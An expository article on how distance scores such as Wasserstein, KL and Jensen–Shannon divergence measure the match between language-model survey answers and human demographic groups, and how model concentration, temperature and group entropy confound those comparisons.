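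So none of these measures depends on how the rest of the group answers. Another imaginary group answers (0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40), with 30% choosing option 2, as in group A. For a model that always picks option 2, both groups have a total variation distance of 0.70, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.49 and a KL(model ‖ group) of 1.20. But most of group A's other answers are one step from option 2 on one side, while the other group's largest block is two steps away on the opposite side. The Wasserstein distances do differ, at 0.80 for group A and 1.10 for the other group.

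With a model this concentrated, all three measures must also rank the groups in the same order on a single question, by the share of each group that gives the repeated answer. Agreement between total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence on the closest group is therefore not independent confirmation. The closest group is the one with the largest share giving that answer, even if most of its members answer differently.

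### Why one direction becomes infinite

The remaining measure, KL(group ‖ model), sums pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) over the options. If some people chose an option, its term grows without limit as the model's share for it approaches 0. One such option with a model share of 0 makes the sum infinite, as *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) explains. KL(model ‖ group) can be finite for the same distributions, because terms with a model share of 0 drop out.

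An infinite value indicates that the model never gives an answer some people give, but the value is the same whether the model omits one rare answer or three common ones. It can also occur because a small sample happened to miss an answer. First-token probabilities are never exactly 0, but they can be small enough to dominate the result.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives every option a small minimum share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) does this when computing the divergence from human answers to a model's. A concentrated model's score then depends heavily on the minimum chosen. If the model that always picks option 2 is given a share of 0.001 on each of the other options, KL(group ‖ model) is 3.56 for group A and 4.25 for group B. With a share of 0.000001, the values are 8.39 and 9.77. The difference between the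 groups doubles from 0.69 to 1.38, although only the minimum has changed. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by using the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.

### A stronger preference for the same answer

In the example with groups A and B, the model's favoured answer and its spread both changed. In the next example, a yes-or-no question, only the strength of the preference changes, as happens when the temperature is lowered. The power in the table below is the exponent 1/T from the temperature formula.

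Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers yes 55% of the time, while 70% of one group and 35% of another answer yes. With two options, the Wasserstein and total variation distances both equal the difference between the shares of yes.

| Power | Model's share of yes | Distance to the 70% group | Distance to the 35% group | Difference between the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 55.0% | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
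| 2 | 59.9% | 0.101 | 0.249 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 73.2% | 0.032 | 0.382 | 0.350 |
| 20 | 98.2% | 0.282 | 0.632 | 0.350 |

The model's favoured answer is yes in every row, but the difference between its two distances, which a study might report as the size of its bias, grows from 0.05 to 0.35. It can't grow further because the groups themselves differ by 0.35. Any model that answers yes more often than both groups will have this maximum difference.

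As the same procedure is applied with greater strength, the distance to the 70% group first shrinks and then grows. A researcher who compared the original model only with the one at power 5 would conclude that training had taught it to match this group almost perfectly. Comparing it only with the model at power 20 would instead suggest that training had damaged the match.

Concentration alone can also have a large effect on the distance in real survey data. Jo tested Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small tuned model from Meta, on the American questions that Santurkar and colleagues collected. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22. Using the best single temperature for all questions lowered it to 0.17, and choosing the best temperature for each question lowered it to 0.11, half the original distance. Neither adjustment changed the model's favoured answers.

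Jo chose each question's temperature using the human answers, and flattening alone can reduce the distance even when the model ranks the options in the wrong order. A smaller distance therefore doesn't mean that the favoured answers were right.

### What to compare a score with

The uniform model gets a seemingly good alignment score of 0.83 with both A and B. Hong and colleagues note that middling distances are hard to interpret without a baseline.

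The simplest baseline is a model that gives every option the same share. On an evenly spaced scale, its alignment score is never below 0.5, so the lower half of the range is of little use for judging a model. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports the distance between people and random answers as a baseline. A concentrated model can score below the uniform baseline even when it favours the right side, as the model that always picks option 2 does with group A. A score below this baseline therefore does not prove that a model leans the wrong way.

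The best achievable distance is usually above 0 because a survey is a sample. Researchers estimate this minimum by resampling the human answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) draws 100 new samples from the original responses, with replacement, and averages their distances from the full sample. The average was about 0.1, compared with 0.2 for a uniform guess. A fall from 0.20 to 0.15 is therefore about half the possible improvement.

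Another way is to split the respondents in half and compare the halves. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) does this for a questionnaire on belief in a just world. The distance between the halves was 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.09. For simulated respondents, the distance averaged 0.19, but the central 95% of configurations ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. So on the same questionnaire, the match could be nearly human or very poor, depending on the settings.

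Bias estimates for small groups need particular care. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled the respondents behind each simulated person and found that the 95% interval for their bias measure was about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. Many differences between models would fit inside the wider interval.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* uses a scale on which a uniform distribution scores 0 and a model scores 100 if its distance from the data is within the range that resampling produces by chance. Hong and colleagues use a significance test instead. They pool the human and model answers, repeatedly reassign them to the two sources at random, and check how often the random difference exceeds the real one. For every demographic group, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers differed significantly from people's on at least 75% of 498 contentious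 questions. Significance depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the difference, and like the distance, it doesn't separate lean from spread.

The distance between two human groups is the most vivid baseline. Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 demographic groups they studied were closer to the American public than any of the nine models they tested was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) computes such distances for 169 combinations of traits, such as race with religion. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) compares each group with other human groups and with groups that a model simulates.

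Comparisons of this kind show how large a distance is but can mislead readers about its cause. Groups A and B are 1.00 apart, and the model that always picks option 2 is 0.80 from A. Saying that the model is almost as far from A as B is would suggest that its answers lean away from A's, but they have the same average and lack only variety. Similarly, a model's answers can be as far from the public's as one party's are from the other's without favoring either party.

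### The scores in recent studies

Distance scores are still standard in 2026, and papers often use several at once. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports both the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance between human and simulated ratings. Merzlyakova and colleagues average the Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances with equal weight. Their average is sensitive to both the order of the answer options and the overlap between the distributions, but a change in it is harder to trace because either distance can cause it.

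Reporting several measures is most useful when readers can check them against each other. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compares models with surveys on religion and society from 12 Asian countries and territories. For Llama 3.2 1B in Taiwan, with English prompts, it lists an alignment score of 0.95 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.88. On a four-option question, a score of 0.95 means a Wasserstein distance of 0.15. All misplaced probability must move at least one step, so total variation is at most 0.15, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed total variation. The two figures could describe the same questions only if those questions had well over ten options. More likely, the score covers non-religious questions, where the paper reports high alignment, and the divergence covers religious ones, where it reports failures.

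A change in a score is as ambiguous as the score itself. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) has models rate how offensive a text is, with and without a description of the person they should represent. It treats a higher score with the description as movement toward that person's group. But a description that only made the ratings more varied could also raise the score. Replacing the model that always picks option 2 with the uniform one raises the alignment score by 0.10 for group A and by 0.23 for group B, even though the uniform model uses no information about either group.

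A growing number of papers add separate measures. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that "a single aggregate number hides exactly the failures we care about" and reports individual, overall and subgroup accuracy separately. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports the variance of the answers alongside the distance. Giving the model a demographic persona reduced the distance for every group except liberals, but its answers still varied less than people's, partly because it often gave only one answer.

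Skobelev and colleagues measure spread separately from lean. They compute the probability that two independent answers match, which is the sum of the squared answer shares, and divide the model's value by the human one. A ratio of 1 means human-like spread, and a higher ratio means too little spread. Before any training on survey data, three of the four small tuned models they tested had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 on three surveys, and the fourth model's ratios were closest to 1. Groups A and B both have a matching probability of 0.30, so their ratio is 1 despite their opposite views. The model that always picks option 2 has a ratio of 3.33 with either group.

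*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports the difference in averages, the difference in standard deviations, and the normalized Wasserstein distance for each question and group. The model that always picks option 2 has a standard deviation 1.0 smaller than either group's. Its average equals group A's and differs from group B's by 1.0.

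## How a group's own spread changes which group looks closest

A distance score also depends on how divided each group of people is. For example, on a four-option scale, imaginary group C answers (0.10, 0.80, 0.10, 0) and imaginary group D answers (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), like group A in the earlier example. Both have an average position of 2.0, but C is close to unanimous, with a normalized entropy of 0.46, while D covers the whole scale, with a normalized entropy of 0.92.

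A model that picks every option equally often has a Wasserstein distance of 0.50 to D and 0.80 to C. A model that always picks option 2 has a distance of 0.80 to D and 0.20 to C. The closer group changes from D to C, although both groups have the same average. The table shows models between these two, which pick option 2 in some share of their replies and pick at random in the rest.

| Replies fixed on option 2 | Distance to C | Distance to D | Closer group |
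|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | D |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 | D |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 | C |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.60 | C |
| All | 0.20 | 0.80 | C |

If training moved a model down this table, a researcher who ranks groups by distance would report that the model used to represent D and now represents C. Readers could take this to mean that the model had switched to an opposing group, although the average answers of C and D are on the same side.

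For a uniform model the link to group spread can be exact. On a yes-or-no question, its distance to a group in which a share p says yes is |p − 0.5|, so the closest group is always the most evenly divided one, whichever answer its majority gives. With k options,

KL(group ‖ uniform) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / (1/k)) = log k − H(group)

so ranking groups by this divergence is the same as ranking them by entropy. Other distances follow entropy less strictly, but they also tend to favour divided groups when the model's answers are close to uniform.

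### The census study

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that this explains much of the published evidence on whose opinions models reflect. They used the same 43 models and 25 census questions as in their tests of option order. The models have 110 million to 175 billion parameters and include base models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and tuned models up to GPT-4. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance, disability, employment and income. The researchers compared the models' answers with those that about 3.2 million people gave in 2019.

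The spread of people's answers varies greatly from question to question. Answers about sex divide almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The base models' answers were nearly uniform after order averaging, so they didn't follow these differences. The tuned models' answers varied in spread, but they usually had higher entropy than the census answers.

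To compare the answers themselves, the researchers averaged KL(model ‖ reference) over the 25 questions, using the national population, each of the 50 states and a uniform distribution as references. Every model was closer to the uniform distribution than to any human population. Tuning didn't consistently bring models closer to the census, and the divergence clearly fell only among the larger models. GPT-4 came closest to the human populations, but it was closer to the census than to the uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

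That count depends partly on the measure. Suppose 2% of people answer yes to a question and a model answers yes 20% of the time. By total variation, the model is closer to the people (0.18) than to an even split (0.30). By KL(model ‖ reference), it is closer to the even split (0.19) than to the people (0.30), because this divergence rises sharply when the model often gives answers that are rare among people. Several census questions have very lopsided answers, so a different measure might have given GPT-4 a somewhat better result.

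The researchers then plotted each model's divergence from each state against the entropy of that state's answers. Although the entropies ranged only from about 0.5 to 0.6, divergence fell steadily as entropy rose. All the models tended to be closest to the states with the most evenly divided answers, and the order of the states was much the same for every model, with or without preference tuning. A ranking of the states that GPT-2 or GPT-4 represents best would therefore mostly show which states have the most even census answers.

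### The same pattern in opinion surveys

Census questions are an unusual test, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the surveys behind the best-known claims about model opinions. They used the Pew questions from Santurkar and colleagues, with 60 American demographic groups, and the cross-national questions from Durmus and colleagues, with about 60 national populations. They also replaced the KL divergence with the scores from the original papers. Groups with higher entropy again had higher scores, most clearly after order averaging. The researchers also report that every model in this replication was closer to a uniform distribution than to any group.

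Group entropy fits several of the earlier results. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. In the Pew data, these are the income, ideological and religious groups whose answers are spread most evenly across the options. Santurkar and colleagues also found that people aged 65 or over and widowed people were poorly represented, and these two groups' answers are the least evenly spread among age groups and marital statuses, respectively. The entropies come from the human answers alone, so this match required no adjustment to the models.

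The match could still reflect a real similarity of opinion. Moderates may be both more divided than other groups and closer to what a base model has learned from text, in which case entropy and lean would predict the same ranking. In one version of the paper, the researchers write that the trend "partially explains" earlier findings. On their project page, *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, they make the stronger claim that "Model alignment is explained by subgroup entropy".

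They go on to suggest that the reported shift of tuned models toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also be an artefact. The evidence for this is weaker, because Santurkar and colleagues observed the shift in OpenAI's tuned models, and the replication on opinion surveys left out all of OpenAI's models because querying them would have cost too much.

Group spread alone also does not easily explain the direction of the shift. If tuned models had only become more concentrated, one would expect them to move closer to older and widowed people, whose answers are the most unanimous. Yet Santurkar and colleagues list both among the groups that current models reflect poorly. A concentrated model comes closer to a unanimous group only if the two favour similar answers, so the result depends on lean as well as spread.

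The replication has exceptions too. On the Pew questions, before order averaging, the scores of Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models did not correlate with group entropy. After averaging, all three followed the same trend as their base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat the averaged answers as the corrected ones, with good reason. When the order is fixed, a model that tends to choose the letter A also tends to choose whichever end of the scale the survey lists first, which can bring it closer to some groups than to others.

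But the three exceptions used the most pre-training compute of the models compared, so they are the most like the assistants that followed them. Someone who asks an assistant a question gets an answer to one layout, and that layout's letter effects influence the answer. For these three models, group entropy doesn't explain whose views such answers resemble.

### Near-uniform answers and reports of collapse

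Order averaging can make a model look undecided even when it is certain in every single order. The tuned models in the census study had about as much A-bias as the base models, so some of their high entropy probably arose this way. This effect removes much of the apparent contradiction between the finding that tuned models are more varied than people and the reports of models that give one answer almost every time.

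When the answer options stay in a fixed order, tuned models give much more concentrated answers than base models. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested 11 matched pairs of base and tuned models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by reading their first-token probabilities on five-point ratings of short texts. Normalized entropy averaged 0.92 for the base models and 0.27 for the tuned ones. Letter preferences don't seem to be the main cause, because over all models and texts the probabilities followed the human ratings (r = 0.83) more than the order of the letters. This overall correlation could still hide order effects on individual texts, and only repeating the ratings in other orders would show how much of the concentration remains after averaging across orders.

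The content of the census questions also matters. They ask about "this person" without saying who the person is, so a model's even split between male and female doesn't reflect indecision, and human raters have little reason to prefer either answer. Near-uniform answers to these questions are therefore weak evidence of how the same model would respond on abortion or gun control. But content can't be the whole explanation, because the models' averaged answers to opinion questions were also closer to uniform than to any group's answers.

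### Tests on later models

The newest models in the census study date from 2024. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* is the most direct later test of the entropy explanation, although it uses ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text is, rather than survey opinions. When the prompt described no person, all the base models and most of the tuned ones were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. The average difference in alignment score between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned models.

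Part of this difference could come from the number of raters. Each text had about six ratings, and many texts had only one Black or one Asian rater. A single rating has no spread, however much the group's members disagree. Suppose two groups have identical opinions, spread evenly over the five points. If one group has very many raters, a uniform model is at distance 0 from it and has an alignment score of 1. If the other group has one rater per text, the distance averages 1.6 steps and the score averages 0.6.

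To remove this effect, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, recalculated the differences and averaged them over 20 draws. To control separately for the model's spread, it counted only whether the model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one.

Under both controls, the base models' group differences shrank considerably and some changed sign, which agrees with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. But every tuned model remained closer to White than to Black raters under both controls, and most of the tuned models' differences by race were larger when only the top rating counted than in the original score. So the spread of the human ratings accounts for most of the apparent favouritism in the base models but not for the racial differences in the tuned ones.

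It is too early to generalise this to other material. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) examined model ratings of offensiveness and politeness from the same source, the POPQUORN dataset, where models also tended to agree more with White raters, though not always significantly. In another dataset, NLPositionality, they agreed less with White raters. The entropy of the human ratings was by far the strongest predictor of agreement across all the datasets, with higher entropy predicting less agreement.

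This result follows from how agreement works, although it first looks like the opposite of the census result. A model that gives one rating per text can agree with at most the share of people who chose the most common rating, and that share shrinks as people become more divided. A similar reversal appears when researchers compare questions instead of groups. Hu and colleagues found base models more accurate on questions with high human entropy and tuned models more accurate on those with low entropy. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo differed significantly from more groups as entropy rose. Whether a divided group looks close or distant therefore depends on how concentrated the model's answers are, as it did with C and D.

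More recent commercial models also show group differences that response habits don't fully explain. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They asked each model every question 20 times, kept its most frequent answer, and averaged that answer's closeness to each respondent's over 45 questions. The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education and higher incomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, average closeness differed by 0.039 between respondents who described their household finances as most comfortable and those who described them as least comfortable.

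Keeping only the model's most frequent answer removes its spread from the score, but people's answering habits still affect the result. Some respondents avoid the ends of a scale, and a model that usually chooses the middle will be closer to them on any topic. Wightman and colleagues therefore calculated scores for an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint. This model was also closer to some groups than to others, but its pattern of scores didn't reproduce the main differences between the real models' scores.

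They caution that answering habits may still contribute to some groups' scores, especially for Mistral Large and a Claude Opus model (version 4.7 in the main text, 4.6 in the appendix), which often choose middle answers. These are also among the models with the highest overall scores, between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.5. Some of that advantage may come from choosing middle answers.

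None of these later studies repeats the original plot on models from 2026 using opinion surveys and group entropies. The entropy explanation has held up well for base models, but for tuned models it remains an alternative to check in each dataset.

### Plotting the score against group entropy

An analyst can run this check with little more than the data behind any table of alignment scores. For each group, they average the normalized entropy of its answers over the questions used in the score. They then plot each group's average entropy on the horizontal axis against its alignment score on the vertical axis, and fit a line.

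If the points lie close to the line, the ranking of the groups mostly reflects how divided each one is. The line typically slopes upward for a model with near-uniform answers and downward for one with concentrated answers. The next step is to look for groups that lie off the line. Groups A and B from the earlier example have the same entropy, but the model that always picks option 2 scores 0.13 higher with A. The difference must therefore come from something else, here the side of the scale on which the model's answers fall.

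Calculating the score that a uniform model would get with each group also helps, and it requires no queries to any model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has an alignment score of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans on the Pew questions. This gap would be weak evidence of a partisan lean if a uniform model were also about 0.05 closer to Democrats, but much stronger evidence if a uniform model were equally close to both parties or closer to Republicans.

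Agreement between models can't replace this comparison. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) scored reward models on the same survey and found that each demographic group ranked similarly across all of them. Shared opinions among the raters could produce this pattern, but so could the groups' own entropies, which don't depend on the model being tested.

Entropy is an imperfect horizontal axis for questions with ordered answers because it ignores their order. It is the same for (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) and (0.50, 0, 0, 0.50), but the uniform model's Wasserstein distance is 1.00 to the first and 0.50 to the second. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate measure of disagreement for ordered questions. Using the uniform model's score as the horizontal axis also avoids the problem, because it measures each group's distance from uniform on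 the same scale as the alignment score.

Group size and how researchers draw group boundaries also affect the plot. Entropy measured from a small sample tends to be too low, so each group should contribute the same number of respondents per question. Broad groups tend to be more varied than the narrower groups inside them. If groups A and B are equally large, their combined answers are uniform, so the uniform model matches the combined population perfectly but is still 0.50 away from each group. A plot that mixes broad and narrow groups can therefore show a trend that comes only from how broad the groups are.

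A line fitted through 60 demographic groups looks more certain than it is, because the same respondents are counted under age, income, religion and so on. Resampling respondents and questions shows which groups' distances from the line are larger than chance would produce. A group on the line may still lean the same way as the model if spread and opinion are correlated across groups.

The three Llama models that broke the pattern are a reason to draw the plot twice, once with a fixed option order and once with answers averaged over option orders. If a departure from the pattern disappears after averaging, it depends on how the options were ordered. A departure that appears in both plots is better evidence that the model's answers favour that group's side.

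## Comparing the model with a sharpened version of each group

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues were the first to try to separate the two changes. They scored nine models against the American groups in the Pew surveys, then repeated part of the comparison with an exaggerated version of each group's answers.

### The groups closest to each model

The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The table gives the opinion alignment scores that Santurkar and colleagues calculated for six of them. The first two are base models and the other four are tuned.

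| Model | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| j1-grande | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
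| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

Both base models were closest to moderates and the lowest income group. Among OpenAI's tuned models, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 show the reported shift toward liberal and wealthy people. The older text-davinci-001 and AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, were still closest to moderates and the lowest income group.

Text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to any other ideological group, but it was further from liberals than davinci was (0.721 against 0.774). It scored lower than davinci for every group in the table.

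The lean also varied by topic. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group closest to text-davinci-003 overall was also the closest on 57.5% of individual topics, averaged over traits such as income and ideology.

The researchers asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of each group, but the gaps between groups remained. The scores slightly overstate how closely the models matched the groups, because for each question the researchers kept whichever of three prompt formats produced answers closest to the human ones.

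They also repeated the main analysis with each question's options in random order. Scores fell a little and the ranking of groups largely held. This makes it less likely that a preference for the letter A produced the ranking.

### Sharpening the group

The low scores of text-davinci-003 may simply reflect its tendency to put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore asked whether the model was giving one particular group's most common answer. To test this, they applied the temperature formula to each group's answers instead of the model's. They used a temperature of 0.001 (given in an appendix), which means raising each share to the power 1,000 and rescaling. If 40.4% of a group chose one option and 40% chose another, the first ends up with about 20,000 times the share of the second. Nearly all of the total share goes to the group's most common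 answer, which the researchers call its modal opinion.

Santurkar and colleagues then compared each model's answers with the actual and the modal opinions of ideological groups on contentious topics. Unlike the other models, text-davinci-003 gave answers that converged on the modal views of liberals and moderates. They conclude that training with human feedback both skews a model toward certain groups and pushes it to "almost embody caricatures of those groups", citing the model's 99% approval rating for Joe Biden. They also warn that if researchers compared only modal answers, they would find the model highly representative of Democrats, even though its answers omit the disagreement among them.

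### A worked question

Suppose imaginary group L answers (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and a model answers (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0). The cumulative shares are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 for the group, and 0.99, 1 and 1 for the model. The gaps between them add up to 0.74, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.74/3 = 0.753.

A uniform model would score 0.750 with L, almost the same as the concentrated model, even though its answers are too spread out rather than too narrow. Raising L to the power 4 and rescaling gives approximately (0.879, 0.114, 0.007, 0.000). Against this sharpened version, the concentrated model's score rises to 0.961 and the uniform model's falls to 0.543. Using both scores therefore distinguishes two models that score nearly the same on the ordinary comparison.

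This comparison also makes it clearer whether the concentrated model leans the same way as the group. The next table adds group R, the mirror image of L, and group M, whose answer distribution is (0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15). All the scores are for the concentrated model.

| Power applied to the group | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual answers) | 0.753 | 0.620 | 0.253 |
| 2 | 0.873 | 0.715 | 0.133 |
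| 4 | 0.961 | 0.834 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

Sharpening raises the score with L and lowers it with R, whose most common answer is at the other end of the scale. If text-davinci-003's answers had been concentrated but unrelated to the ones liberals favour, sharpening the liberals' answers would not have produced a close match.

The test also addresses the objection that alignment scores reflect how divided each group is. At power 1,000, every group with a clear leading answer is equally unanimous, so the group's original spread can no longer affect how close the model appears to it.

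Sharpening can erase differences between groups, as the last row shows. L and M favour the same option, and at power 1,000 they become identical, although L originally favours it much more strongly. The test can then separate groups only on questions where their most common answers differ. This may be why text-davinci-003 matched the modal views of both liberals and moderates. A match with both is weaker evidence of a partisan lean than a match with liberals alone would be.

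### The choice of power, and near ties

Santurkar and colleagues report that their results were fairly robust to the choice of temperature. This is plausible for very low temperatures, where a group with a clear favourite looks the same at power 100 as at power 1,000. The choice matters more at lower powers. For example, the concentrated model's lead with L over M is 0.133 on the actual answers, 0.158 at power 2, 0.127 at power 4 and zero at power 1,000. No single power is correct, so an analyst should report results for several.

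When two options nearly tie, high powers magnify tiny differences. For example, the concentrated model scores 0.51 with a polarised group that answers (0.41, 0.10, 0.09, 0.40). If one percentage point moves from the first option to the last, the score is 0.50. After sharpening at power 1,000, the same change takes the score from 0.997 to 0.003, because nearly all of the group's share moves from the first option to the last. At power 4, the score only moves from 0.53 to 0.48. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the gap between two such shares has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance largely determines which option leads.

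Near ties are most likely on divided questions, where lost diversity also matters most. Resampling the respondents and sharpening each new sample would show which questions have a stable leading answer.

### What the test can't say about training

A match with a sharpened group describes only the finished model. Showing that training caused the lean still requires comparing the model with the base model it was trained from, and text-davinci-003 was not trained from davinci. According to the appendix, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by training code-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. The study did not include code-davinci-002 among its nine models, so it has no base model to compare with either of them.

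The scores of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 can still be compared. Liberals were already the ideological group closest to text-davinci-002, which, according to the appendix, had learned from example answers rather than preferences. From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, the score with liberals fell by 0.046 and the score with conservatives by 0.065, so the gap between the two groups doubled from 0.019 to 0.038. A stronger preference for the same answers could have widened the gap.

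AI21's models are the study's closest to a matched pair, because the appendix describes j1-grande-v2-beta as a tuned version of j1-grande. The lean hardly changed between the two. The lead of moderates over liberals shrank from 0.024 to 0.016, and the lead of the lowest income group over the highest shrank from 0.031 to 0.023. The study's strongest evidence for a lean comes from models without a base model for comparison.

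With a proper matched pair, an analyst can sharpen the base model as well as the groups. If the base model's answer probabilities are (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10), sharpening alone can produce the concentrated model. If they are (0.30, 0.45, 0.15, 0.10), sharpening cannot make option 1 the most likely answer, so something else in the training must have changed the order.

### Flattening the model instead

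The analyst can also flatten the model instead of sharpening the group, by raising the model's temperature until its entropy equals the group's. The remaining distance can't come from a difference in entropy, so it reflects how the model ranks the options.

Raising the model's temperature until its entropy matches the group's uses the order of the less popular answers, which sharpening discards. Suppose one model's probabilities are exactly group L raised to the power 8, about (0.983, 0.017, 0.00006, 0.00000001). A second model has the second and fourth probabilities exchanged, so its second most likely answer is at the far end of the scale. Their alignment scores with L are 0.756 and 0.767, so the model with the wrong order scores slightly higher. At temperature 8, both have the same entropy as L. The first becomes L exactly and scores 1, while the second becomes (0.50, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30)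 and scores 0.833.

Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) describes items on which a model and people had equal entropy but very different probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 matched the entropy of the training text, but the generated continuations fit that text less well than the real ones did. A test for lean measures the mismatch that remains after entropy is matched.

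*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models with people who took exams and chose the temperature that minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers. This rule suits a study of how close a model can get to human answers, but it can mislead when the aim is to separate lean from spread, because the best temperature for a model that leans the opposite way from the group may be infinite. For example, fitting the model that equals L to the power 8 to group R would make it uniform, and its opposite lean would be mistaken for excessive concentration.

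Flattening also moves the average answer. In the example above, the first model's average position goes from 1.02 to 1.75, although its ranking of the options stays the same. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) propose correcting this on ordered scales by multiplying each flattened probability by exp(βrₖ), where rₖ is the position of option k, and choosing β to restore the original average. They fitted the temperature on all questions except the one they were testing. On World Values Survey questions, the variance of the simulated answers came much closer to that of real respondents' answers.

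Their correction works best when the average is well inside the scale. The model (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0) has an average of 1.01, and no distribution on this scale with that average can have a variance above 0.03. Since the variance of L is 0.79, the analyst can't both keep the model's average and restore the spread, and must choose one.

### Probabilities that have reached zero

Changing the temperature cannot make an option with a probability of zero more likely, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. As the temperature rises, (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0) approaches (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0), which has a normalized entropy of 0.50. L has a normalized entropy of 0.82, so no temperature can make the two match.

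Rounding often produces zeros in published or stored probabilities, and counts of sampled replies produce them even more easily. With 50 replies, the model that equals L to the power 8 has a 43% chance of giving the same answer every time, and the resulting distribution can't be flattened. In the test by Jang and colleagues, most of the 100 combinations of respondent and question showed no variation, and another 23 produced one answer more than 90% of the time.

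Errors in very small probabilities hardly affect an ordinary score, but flattening magnifies them. For Santurkar and colleagues, OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens, and AI21's only 10. When an option letter was missing, they gave it the largest probability it could have had. At temperature 8, an option 100 million times less likely than the most likely option ends up with a tenth of that option's probability. If the recorded upper bound were one ten-thousandth of the most likely option's probability instead, the result would be almost a third.

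Sampling at a higher temperature does not necessarily restore the spread of a population's answers either. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested simulated respondents on a six-item questionnaire with five answers per item. Answers generated without any description of a person had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 bits for real people. Conditioning the simulated respondents on one other questionnaire raised the average to 2.01 bits, and no increase in temperature had a comparable effect.

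Information about answers that have disappeared has to come from another procedure, such as asking the model for percentages. Liu and colleagues built a "balanced" distribution meant to reflect both a model's option probabilities and its stated percentages. Its normalized entropy averaged 0.73, close to the 0.75 for humans, although they did not optimise for entropy. But a distribution that draws on stated percentages no longer describes only how the model answers.

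### Scoring the less popular answers

Instead of changing the temperature, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, leave out the answer people chose most often and compare the rest. To calculate their score, TailJSD, they rescale the remaining shares in each distribution to add up to 1 and take the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two. Their worked example matches the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence with natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.83.

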